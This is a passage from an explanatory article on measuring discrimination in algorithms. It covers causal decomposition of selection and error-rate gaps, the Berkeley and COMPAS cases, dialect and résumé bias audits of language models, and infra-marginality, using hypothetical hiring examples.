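| Share holding the certificate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate with the certificate | 70% | 80% |
| Selection rate without it | 20% | 30% |
| Overall selection rate | 50% | 50% |

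Model 2 satisfies demographic parity, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would find no disparity. But if the software treated Blue applicants as Green and they kept their certificates, it would select 60% × 80% + 40% × 30% = 60% of them, up from 50%. The direct effect of being Green is therefore +10 points. If they also had the certificates they would have had as Green applicants, the rate would fall back to 50%. The certificate therefore contributes −10 points, as in Model 1, and this cancels the direct effect.

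Model 2 is not counterfactually fair, whatever we assume about who would have held a certificate in the other group. A Blue applicant without the certificate has a 20% chance of selection. Had she been Green, her chance would have been at least 30%, with or without the certificate. The groups' selection rates alone don't reveal this difference. People will disagree about whether it is a fault. If employers' past discrimination explains why fewer Green applicants hold the certificate, the company may have intended the +10 points as compensation. Someone who thinks the software should never take group into account will object to the extra points.

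In a more extreme simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a gap of less than 1 point hid direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each. The effects are usually smaller in real data. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) analysed 466,566 home loan records from Washington State in 2016. The acceptance rate was only 0.5 points higher for non-Asian applicants than for Asian applicants. The estimated direct effect favoured non-Asian applicants by 3.0 points, while the indirect effect (0.9 points) and the spurious effect (1.7 points) favoured Asian applicants.

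This is a real-world counterpart to Model 2, but it is weak evidence that lenders reacted to race, because the only mediators in the graph were income and loan amount. If lenders also considered credit history, for instance, and it differed between the groups, the 3 points would include the effect of that difference.

Large gaps can also have very different compositions. In the Adult census data, Kohankhaki and colleagues found that white people were 10.4 points more likely than others to earn over $50,000. They attributed 1.5 points to a direct effect of race, 3.2 to an indirect effect through mediators such as education and occupation, and 5.7 to confounders, including age, sex and marital status. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) found a gender gap of about 19 points in the same data and attributed about 16 of them to a direct effect. Such results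 depend on whether the analyst treats each variable as a mediator or a confounder. If race influences whether people marry, marital status is a mediator, and some of the 5.7 points belong to the indirect effect.

The direct effect is an average, so it may be zero if one university department favours men and another favours women, as Bhadane and colleagues point out. An analyst who suspects this has to estimate direct effects for subgroups as well.

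### Splitting an error-rate gap

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) extends the method to gaps in error rates. It begins with an imaginary population where race, prior convictions and a demographic trait such as age group coincide perfectly, so that all black defendants have prior convictions and no white defendants do. One model flags defendants by race, another by convictions and a third by the demographic trait. Each model flags all the black defendants who would not reoffend and none of the white ones, so the false positive gap is always 100 points. But the gap is entirely direct for the model that uses race, indirect for the one that uses convictions and spurious for the one that uses the demographic trait.

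The formula has the same form as before. For false positive rates in the hiring example, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = 0) = DE₀(B→G) − IE₀(G→B) − SE₀(G→B),

where the subscript 0 means that each effect concerns only unqualified applicants and holds their lack of qualification fixed. For the direct effect in a criminal court, we take a white defendant who does not reoffend and ask what the model would have predicted if it had treated him as black, with the same criminal record. For the indirect effect, we change his record to what it would have been if he had been a black man who does not reoffend.

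A simulation in the paper shows why the split matters when fixing a model. An ordinary model had a false positive gap of 47.6 points. Zhang and Bareinboim then trained a second model under a constraint that halved the gap to 23.8 points, and accuracy stayed at 90.4%. However, its direct effect was 62.0 points, up from 38.1 in the ordinary model. The direct effect ran in the opposite direction to the overall gap, so this model had narrowed the gap by depending more strongly on group membership, much as Model 2 does. A third model, constrained to halve each of the three effects separately, had the same 23.8-point gap with a direct effect of 19.1 points and an accuracy of 90.1%.

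Error-rate gaps are harder to split than selection gaps. Splitting them requires knowing what a defendant's record would have been if his race had been different and his later behaviour the same. But prior convictions help predict who reoffends, so people who do not reoffend tend to have shorter records. Zhang and Bareinboim could not separate this association from the effect they wanted to measure in their graph for COMPAS as long as the model used prior convictions.

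They therefore trained models on the COMPAS data without using prior convictions as an input. The direct effect on the false positive rate was 6.6 points in an unconstrained model and still 1.5 points in a model trained to equalise false positive rates. Limiting the direct effect itself reduced it to 0.1 points. That model was 72.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained model that used prior convictions.

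The hiring company similarly couldn't use the certificate figures alone to split Model 1's 20-point gap in true positive rate, because they don't show how many qualified applicants hold the certificate. If the certificate also makes people better at the job, it plays the same role as prior convictions.

### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known real example of a gap that changes on closer inspection comes from Berkeley, where the admission rates of 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants differed by nearly 10 points in 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the 101 departments and, as Bhadane and colleagues recount, found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates once they compared applicants to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions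 committees had shown no pattern of discrimination.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) reproduces it with a causal model of two departments. In the model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, and the rest apply to the arts and humanities. The sciences admit 80% of applicants of either sex, and the arts and humanities admit 10%. Overall, the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. The 14-point gap is entirely indirect because it comes only from the choice of department.

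A small change to the model also shows how a gap can reverse. Suppose each department's admission rate were 5 points higher for women than for men, so that the sciences admitted 85% of the women who applied and the arts and humanities admitted 15%. The university's overall rate for women would then be 50%, still 9 points below the rate for men, although women had the higher rate in both departments.

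Comparing applicants within departments isolates the direct effect only if nothing else influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to Bickel's analysis and gave an applicant's state of residence as an example. Technical skill could also influence both. If women applied to a technical department only when they were exceptionally skilled, fair decisions would admit a larger share of female applicants than of male applicants, so equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination.

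Bhadane and colleagues (2025) worked out what the data can show if such hidden confounders exist. They assume that nothing confounds sex itself and that there is no selection bias. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then each person would either get into a given department or not, whatever their sex. Consider the men who applied to that department and got in. As a share of all men, they cannot exceed the share of people whom the department would admit. Likewise, the women who applied and were turned down cannot, as a share of all women, exceed the share whom it would reject. Everyone belongs to one category or the other, so for every department d,

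P(applied to d and admitted | man) + P(applied to d and rejected | woman) ≤ 1.

The same must hold with the sexes swapped. These conditions are known as instrumental-variable inequalities, and Pearl derived them for a different purpose. If the assumptions hold, data that violate the inequalities prove that sex had a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues tested the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of admission probabilities that were plausible given the data, and none violated the inequalities. They also proved that any data satisfying the inequalities can be explained by a causal model without a direct effect. Models with a direct effect can produce such data too, so they conclude that whether sex had a direct effect at Berkeley is "undecidable".

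The test is also very easy to pass. The sum above can exceed 1 only if more than half of the applicants of at least one sex apply to the same department. Because applications were spread over six departments, the data were unlikely to fail the test even if every department had discriminated. Bickel's comparison could have detected discrimination much more easily, but only by assuming that there were no hidden confounders.

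### What the COMPAS gap consists of

The dispute over COMPAS concerned records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica assembled and later published, and which researchers have been reanalysing ever since. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe two main criticisms of ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often. One is that comparing false positive rates doesn't account for how often each group reoffends. For instance, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that more black defendants had high scores partly because more of them had prior arrests, which predict reoffending. The other is that the finding leaves out false negatives, people labelled low-risk who go on to reoffend.

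According to the argument about prior arrests, the groups' scores differ through an indirect effect, by way of a variable that a court may reasonably consider. We can check how much of the gap this effect explains. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, did this by comparing white defendants with all others. They treated juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators, and age and sex as confounders. They split the gap between the groups in recorded reoffending within two years, in Northpointe's predictions, and in the predictions of a model they built with the direct and indirect effects of race removed.

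The table shows how many percentage points each pathway adds to the gap, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the pathway contributes to a higher rate for non-white defendants. The table reverses the paper's signs for the indirect and spurious effects so that the rows add up to the gap.

| Pathway | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
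| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect (offences and charge) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious (age and sex) | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

The gap in Northpointe's predictions was about twice the gap in recorded reoffending. Criminal history and the current charge explain a large part of the gap in predictions, but race also had a direct effect of 6 points on the predictions and no detectable direct effect on reoffending. The recorded offences, charge, age and sex are therefore not enough to explain the gap in predictions. This doesn't prove that Northpointe's software used race as an input, because it may have used other information that differed by race and that the graph left out.

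Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reach a similar conclusion. Using causal methods, they found that the COMPAS data contain racial bias and that common prediction models made it worse. They also warn that the data record arrests rather than crimes, so the 8-point gap in the table may partly reflect policing.

### From statistical to predictive parity

Plečko and Bareinboim use the split to reinterpret the familiar conflict between statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) and predictive parity (their term for calibration, whether the prediction is a score or a yes-or-no decision). A predictor cannot satisfy both if the outcome is associated with the group, except in degenerate cases. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a range of standards lies between the two, and that the right one depends on which pathways a court or regulator considers legitimate.

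They propose a rule for each pathway:

- If a pathway is not legitimate, the attribute should have no effect on the prediction through it.
- If a pathway is legitimate, the attribute's effect on the prediction through it should equal its effect on the actual outcome.

If no pathway is legitimate, all the effects must be zero, which results in statistical parity. If every pathway is legitimate, the prediction must reproduce all the differences in the outcome, which leads to predictive parity. If a court accepts only some pathways, the standard falls between these two.

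In the example, a court allows the effect through age and sex but not the direct effect or the effect through criminal history and charge. Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden pathways, at 6.0 and 7.7 points. They pass on the permitted pathway because the effect there, 3.8 points, is not significantly different from the 3.2 points in recorded reoffending. The adjusted predictor passes on all three pathways, and it is closer to statistical parity but further from predictive parity than Northpointe's predictions.

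Plečko and Bareinboim then built predictors for four possible rulings, none of which permitted a direct effect. When the ruling allowed no pathways, the gap in predictions was smallest and the departure from predictive parity was largest. When it allowed both the confounders and the mediators, the gap was largest, the departure was smallest, and the predictor was more accurate. The other two rulings fell in between, but allowing only the confounders, age and sex, made little difference. The results therefore depended mostly on whether the ruling allowed the mediators, criminal history and the current charge.

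Northpointe's measure, the rearrest rate among people with a higher-risk label, suits someone who accepts every pathway. But even then, Plečko and Bareinboim's rule requires the direct effect on predictions to match the direct effect on reoffending. They estimated these effects at 6.0 and −0.1 points, so Northpointe's predictions would probably fail this part of the test whichever pathways one accepts. ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, does not correspond to accepting every pathway or to accepting none.

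A gap can also grow when someone turns a score into a decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has previously hired 49% of women and 51% of men. The company trains software to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, using only the applicant's sex. The estimates are perfectly accurate, at 49% for every woman and 51% for every man. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women, so the 2-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

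Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under their causal assumptions, the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts. Any additional effect in the decisions must come from the cut-off or from a suboptimal score. In their COMPAS analysis, which used a cut-off of 50%, the indirect effect on Northpointe's score was smaller than the indirect effect on recorded reoffending, but the cut-off added to the gap along all three pathways. A court that considers criminal history a legitimate factor would therefore also have to decide whether a cut-off may magnify the differences that come through criminal history.

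## What do observed disparities reveal that counterfactual tests miss?

Suppose the company replaces its software again, this time with Model 3. The new model gives applicants with the same certificate status the same chance of selection, whatever their group.

| Model 3 | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Share holding the certificate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate with the certificate | 70% | 70% |
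| Selection rate without it | 20% | 20% |
| Overall selection rate | 50% | 40% |

Swapping Blue and Green names on all 2,000 files would not change any of Model 3's decisions, so it passes every paired test. It still selects 50% of Blue applicants and only 40% of Green applicants. Model 1 had a 20-point gap, half of it direct and half through the certificate. Model 3 has no direct effect, so its remaining 10-point gap comes entirely through the certificate.

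### Disadvantages that arise before the decision

A paired test misses this gap because it changes the name but not the certificate. A causal-model estimate would detect the gap if group membership affects who gets a certificate. For example, if schools in Green neighbourhoods didn't offer the course, some Green applicants would have held the certificate had they been Blue, and their chance of selection would have been 70% instead of 20%.

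Economists make a similar distinction. The review *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Bohren, Hull and Imas divide total discrimination into a direct component, which comes from the decision-maker, and a systemic component, which comes from biases the person met earlier, for instance in school or in previous jobs. If earlier discrimination explains why fewer Green applicants hold the certificate, Model 3's whole gap is systemic.

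*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) argues that audits necessarily underestimate discrimination, partly because they usually examine one job search or credit application rather than what accumulates over a lifetime. Selection rates include accumulated disadvantages, at least among people who apply. But the paper also mentions that employers fill many jobs through personal contacts, where there may be no applications to compare, and this limits selection rates as well as audits.

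Passing a paired test may not settle the legal question either. As *What's in a Name?* (2024) explains, anti-discrimination law also covers disparate impact, where a policy that does not depend on race affects racial groups differently without a sound justification. For Model 3, much would depend on whether people need the certificate to do the job. The company can't determine that from the selection rates, but the disparity in them shows that it needs to find out.

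### Dialect and other signals that name swaps leave out

A name is only one of the signals of group membership in an application. "What's in a Name?" acknowledges that its audit of language models identifies the effect of names, not of race itself. Someone's dialect, languages or hobbies can also suggest their background, and these stay the same when an evaluator swaps the name.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, compared groups and swapped names in the same study. They recorded practice job interviews with 100 people in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, and removed names and places from the transcripts. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, then scored the transcripts out of 5. On hireability, positive impression and storytelling, median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK ones. UK transcripts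 still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling after adjustment for sentence length, vocabulary and readability.

They then inserted names suggesting different genders, castes and regions of India into 50 of the Indian transcripts. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of caste or region, and a small effect of gender did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. An auditor with only these results would have found little to report.

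The study does not prove that the models penalised Indian speech patterns. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older, and all the UK participants spoke English as their first language. Nobody measured how well the candidates would have done a job, and the speech recognition software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues did not swap Indian names for British ones, so the name test and the group comparison concern different attributes. The group comparison still identified a gap to investigate further, which the name test would have missed.

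The evidence on dialect is more controlled. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. These figures combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets in each dialect, so topic differences may explain part of the gap. The two kinds of text did give broadly consistent results.

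When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the models' top five adjectives were all positive, but the top five they associated with African American English were all negative. A test that names the group can therefore give a reassuring result for a model that reacts strongly to how members of the group write.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but later studies found similar patterns. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Each pair said the same thing in the two dialects. All three models generally gave the Standard American English version higher scores for traits such as articulation and lower scores for traits such as incoherence. The differences mostly grew when a model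 rated both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%, though the increase was less consistent in other versions of LLaMA. An audit that scores each application separately may therefore understate the bias of a tool that ranks applicants against each other.

The problem also occurs in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) measured how closely models' decisions about dialect speakers followed human stereotypes, on a scale where 0 means no bias. For the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91.

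The languages and hobbies listed on a résumé can also affect how language models judge it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that they associated with one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. When 18 models compared the variants with the original résumés, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by about 7 percentage points on average, and the variants for Chinese men usually did best. Some of the added activities, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to a job, but the Chinese version still won most often in a further test on four models where only the stated language differed.

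However, a model that can recognise an applicant's background does not necessarily act on it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) kept the stated language the same in 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only the prose about community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. When the same models scored the résumés for a job, the average difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted everyone, so this part of the study could show little about shortlisting.

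Chen and Xiao also show how a paired test can create a gap. When they made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. The models tended to choose whichever résumé came first. Once Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity disappeared. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and presented each pair in both orders, so forced choices and résumé order are unlikely to explain their result.

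All these dialect and résumé experiments are counterfactual tests. They can test any signal in a text, but only if an evaluator thinks to change it. Selection rates reflect the effect of every signal the model uses, including ones nobody has suspected. They also reflect any real differences in qualification, so a gap in selection rates cannot show which signal, if any, is responsible.

### Features associated with a group but not caused by it

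Even an estimate based on a causal model can miss a gap. If group membership were associated with holding the certificate but did not cause it, Model 3 would be counterfactually fair despite its 10-point gap, like the rule that selected only applicants from wealthy families. Anthis and Veitch found conditions under which counterfactual fairness matches a group metric, but those conditions rule out this kind of association.

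Jung and colleagues studied the same problem in image classifiers. They wanted to know whether a classifier's prediction would change if the person in a photograph were of the other sex. Because nobody can take that second photograph, they edited test photographs from two popular face datasets, CelebA and LFW. They used the image editor InstructPix2Pix, with instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

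The editor produced 720 pairs of images for CelebA and 632 for LFW. Five people then judged whether each edit had correctly changed features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline and left the rest of the face alone. Jung and colleagues kept the pairs that at least three of them approved, which left 230 for the new dataset CelebA-CF and 144 for LFW-CF. Five other people checked these pairs and found, by majority vote, that the edit had correctly changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of the LFW-CF pairs. Hair colour and smiling were unchanged in 96.0% and 93.8% of the checks.

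The study used two main metrics:

- **Counterfactual disparity** is the share of edited pairs in which the classifier's prediction flips.
- **The equalized odds gap** is the difference between the sexes in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. Jung and colleagues measured it on the original test sets.

Jung and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with several they trained to ignore sex. Augmentation adds edited images to the training data. Counterfactual pairing also penalises the classifier for responding differently to a photograph and its edited version. The last row of the table shows their own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation.

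| Training method | CelebA: flips | CelebA: equalized odds gap | LFW: flips | LFW: equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 18.06% | 7.66 points |
| Augmentation | 4.65% | 44.71 points | 12.15% | 7.86 points |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 9.20% | 8.74 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 7.94% | 1.88 points |

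On CelebA, counterfactual pairing reduced flips by three-quarters, while the equalized odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. The rise may be due to chance, because the ordinary classifier's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points over four training runs, but pairing clearly did not reduce the gap. An auditor who counted only flips would have seen a large improvement and missed that the classifier's error rates still differed greatly between men and women.

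Jung and colleagues explain this with a third feature, G, that is associated with sex but not caused by it. In their main example, G is hair length. Write X_Y for the part of the image that shows the label, such as hair colour, and X_G for the part that shows G. They prove that a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max d(X_G, X_G′),

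where the sum runs over the values of X_Y and

d(X_G, X_G′) = |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|.

The left side is the gap between the sexes for people with the same true label. On the right, d is how much the prediction changes when hair length changes and hair colour stays the same. If hair length can never change the probability of a "blond" prediction by more than 5 points, the gap cannot exceed 5 points. If hair length can change it by up to 60 points, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 60, so a high bound does not prove that a large gap exists.

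To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. This changed the ordinary classifier's prediction in 15.3% of cases and the counterfactual pairing classifier's in 20.4%. They suggest that classifiers use both sex and hair length as shortcuts for detecting blond hair, so a classifier that can no longer use one relies more on the other. In a separate experiment with artificial image noise, they varied how strongly the protected attribute was associated with G. As the association grew stronger, counterfactual pairing kept flips low but not the equalized odds gap.

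Jung and colleagues' own method starts from the ordinary classifier, which depended less on hair length than the pairing classifier did. The method averages the ordinary classifier's internal representations of each photograph and its edited version, then trains a new classifier to match that average on both images. On CelebA, changing hair length altered only 10.9% of the new classifier's predictions. Its equalized odds gap fell to 13.23 points and its flips to 4.44%, while accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 93.1%. When they started from the pairing classifier instead, the gap was 34.5 points, which supports their view that dependence on hair length was a large part of the problem.

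There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the editor failed more often on CelebA photographs of men (80%) than of women (57%), so about two-thirds of the pairs in CelebA-CF began as photographs of women, and the flip rates mostly describe those pairs. Second, the interpretation depends on how one draws the causal graph. Jung and colleagues define sex by visible bodily characteristics, which do not affect hair length. Someone who defines sex as a social category could argue that it does affect hair length, so a counterfactual image should change that too. The flip rate might then have exposed the problem. The equalized odds gap is the same under either definition.

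### Errors that fall more heavily on one group

Counterfactual fairness also does not measure whether decisions are correct. Its formula compares a prediction with the prediction in a counterfactual world and omits the true outcome Y, so software that selected applicants by tossing a coin would satisfy it. Kusner and colleagues say the definition is "agnostic" about how good a predictor is.

Suppose the company drops the certificate and selects everyone who passes an aptitude test. Suppose also that half of each group passes, and that nobody's result would have been different had they belonged to the other group. But the test predicts qualification less accurately for Green applicants. Blue schools teach the skills that the job requires, and pupils with high aptitude usually learn them. Few Green schools teach these skills, so Green applicants tend to learn them at work, if they get the chance,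 and whether they have the skills depends less on aptitude.

| Aptitude test | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 450 / 500 = 90% | 280 / 400 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 50 / 500 = 10% | 220 / 600 = 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% | 280 / 500 = 56% |

Changing an applicant's group does not change the rule's decision, whether the evaluator swaps a name or uses a full causal model, so the rule is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies demographic parity. Yet it rejects 30% of qualified Green applicants and only 10% of qualified Blue ones. The noise helps unqualified Green applicants, 37% of whom are hired, but that does not help the 120 qualified people the company rejected.

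Refining the causal model would not reveal this problem as long as the test checks only whether the decision depends on group. We could relabel every qualified applicant as unqualified, and vice versa, without changing the test's result. Only a measure that uses the outcome can show how many mistakes a rule makes or whom they affect.

The result would be different if group membership affected the test score itself, for example if the company used speech recognition software that makes more mistakes with Green accents. Some Green applicants would then have passed if they had been Blue, and a causal-model estimate would count their decisions as flips. But the estimate would not show how many of those applicants could do the job, because it counts a flip the same way whether or not the applicant is qualified.

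*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that counterfactual error rates, unlike the other causal notions it covers, include both the prediction and the true outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim used these rates to split error-rate gaps by source. Applied to the aptitude test, they would classify the whole 20-point gap in true positive rate as spurious, because no decision depends on group. "Spurious" describes only the gap's source, and qualified Green applicants still lose jobs because of the gap.

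Kusner and colleagues deliberately left the outcome out of their definition because recorded outcomes, such as arrests, can be biased. They still use the outcome when training a model, to find the most accurate predictor that meets their definition. Error rates can add the missing information about outcomes, but only if the company's record of who was qualified is reliable.

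## When does an observed error-rate gap mislead?

The aptitude test rejected 30% of qualified Green applicants and 10% of qualified Blue ones, and only the error rates revealed this. But an error-rate gap doesn't always mean the model is faulty. A gap can appear even when a model estimates everyone's chances correctly. The way the company obtained its records can also make a gap appear or disappear.

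### Accurate scores with unequal error rates

Suppose the company recruits for a second job and receives 1,000 new applications from each group. This time, the software scores each applicant's chance of being qualified, and the company selects everyone who scores at least 0.5. The scores are accurate for both groups, so 20% of applicants who score 0.2 are qualified, as are 60% of those who score 0.6 and 90% of those who score 0.9. Half of each group scores 0.2. The other half scores 0.9 in the Blue group and 0.6 in the Green group.

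| Second job | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (score 0.2) | 500, of whom 100 are qualified | 500, of whom 100 are qualified |
| Selected | 500 with a score of 0.9, of whom 450 are qualified | 500 with a score of 0.6, of whom 300 are qualified |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 450 / 550 = 82% | 300 / 400 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 50 / 450 = 11% | 200 / 600 = 33% |

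Both groups face the same cut-off, and a given score means the same in both. Yet unqualified Green applicants are three times as likely to get the job as unqualified Blue ones, and qualified Green applicants are less likely to get it than qualified Blue ones. The gaps arise only because the Green applicants above the cut-off are closer to it, so more of them turn out to be unqualified.

To close the gaps, the company would have to treat people with the same chance differently. It could raise Green's true positive rate to 82% by selecting about 136 Green applicants who score 0.2 while still rejecting every Blue applicant with that score, but Green's false positive rate would rise from 33% to about 52%. It could instead lower Green's false positive rate to 11% by selecting only a third of the Green applicants who score 0.6, but Green's true positive rate would fall to 25%. With these scores,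 the company can satisfy equalized odds only by making worse decisions about Blue applicants, for example by rejecting about 71 who score 0.9 and selecting about 134 who score 0.2.

An error-rate gap can mislead when groups have different risk distributions. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A cut-off matters most for marginal applicants, whose scores are close to it, but an error rate also averages over people far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates therefore reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

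The problem is familiar from research on police searches. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) traces the first detailed discussion to a 2002 work by Ayres, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example. Suppose white drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches will then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. An auditor comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that officers searched black drivers on weaker grounds. The 2017 study instead uses a "threshold test", which estimates how much evidence officers required before searching each group. This avoids the mistake but relies on a simplified model of how officers behave.

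Nor does the gap depend on the particular numbers in the hiring example. If scores are accurate, each group's average score equals its base rate, p. Write m₁ for the average score of qualified people and m₀ for that of unqualified people, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Then p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ in each group, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

p(Blue) − p(Green) = [p(Blue) − p(Green)] · (m₁ − m₀).

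If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1, which is possible only if every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. So when base rates differ, an accurate but imperfect score must produce unequal error rates at some cut-off. Smola and Smola (2026) use this argument in *The Pokémon Theorem* to derive a well-known result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. A gap can also arise when base rates are equal. If half of the Blue group scored 0.9 and half scored 0.1, while half of the Green group scored 0.6 and half scored 0.4, then 50% of each group would be qualified, but the true positive rates would be 90% for Blue and 60% for Green.

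The same paper's main theorem is that no finite checklist of group criteria can certify fairness. Whenever the groups' data differ, a model that passes every criterion on the list still violates some other one. Smola and Smola call this "residual unfairness", but their proof applies to any difference between the groups' data, whatever its cause. An auditor who keeps adding criteria can therefore always find a violation, even if the model has no fault.

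Ordinary people also seem to care about the cause of a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants about a hypothetical medical decision. Their fairness judgements depended partly on what they believed had caused the disparity, and they did not equate fairness with simple statistical parity.

The aptitude test is a similar case. In both groups, most applicants who passed were qualified and most who failed were not. If the company knew nothing else about the applicants, selecting everyone who passed was the most accurate rule, and changing the cut-off would not have made the test more informative about Green applicants.

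### Which gaps to expect from the best possible model

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which gaps would remain even with the best possible predictor, one that gives the exact probability of the outcome given the features it uses. The paper considers one such predictor that uses group membership as a feature and one that doesn't.

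Whether an observed error-rate gap misleads depends on how the groups differ. Six causal graphs describe these differences. In three, the features influence the outcome, as schooling influences whether someone can do a job. In the other three, the outcome influences the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In all six, an unrecorded factor that affects the features or the outcome is distributed differently in the two groups, but group membership itself causes neither the features nor the outcome.

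The table covers the four simpler graphs and a predictor that doesn't use group membership. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group. Equalized odds here means equal error rates at every cut-off. "No" means that even the best possible predictor may lack the property.

| Setting | How the groups differ | Calibration | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
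| Covariate shift | They have different features, but the same features mean the same chance of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | They have similar features, but the same features mean different chances | No | No |
| Label shift | The outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar features | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The outcome is equally common, but people with the same outcome have different features | No | No |

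The two remaining graphs combine these differences and guarantee neither property. If the predictor also uses group membership, it is calibrated in all six settings, but none guarantees equalized odds. In every setting, the best possible predictor can perform better for one group than the other, whether or not it uses group membership. The second job is a case of covariate shift if the features behind the scores mean the same thing for Blue and Green applicants.

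Under label shift, unlike in the other cases, equal error rates can be the misleading result. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a condition that affects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. In both groups, a single measurement averages 1 in people with the condition and −1 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. From these settings, we can calculate how the best possible predictors would perform at a cut-off of 0.5.

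| Best possible predictor | Measure | Group with 50% affected | Group with 10% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without group membership | True positive rate | 72% | 72% |
| | False positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| | Accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| With group membership | True positive rate | 84% | 46% |
| | False positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| | Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

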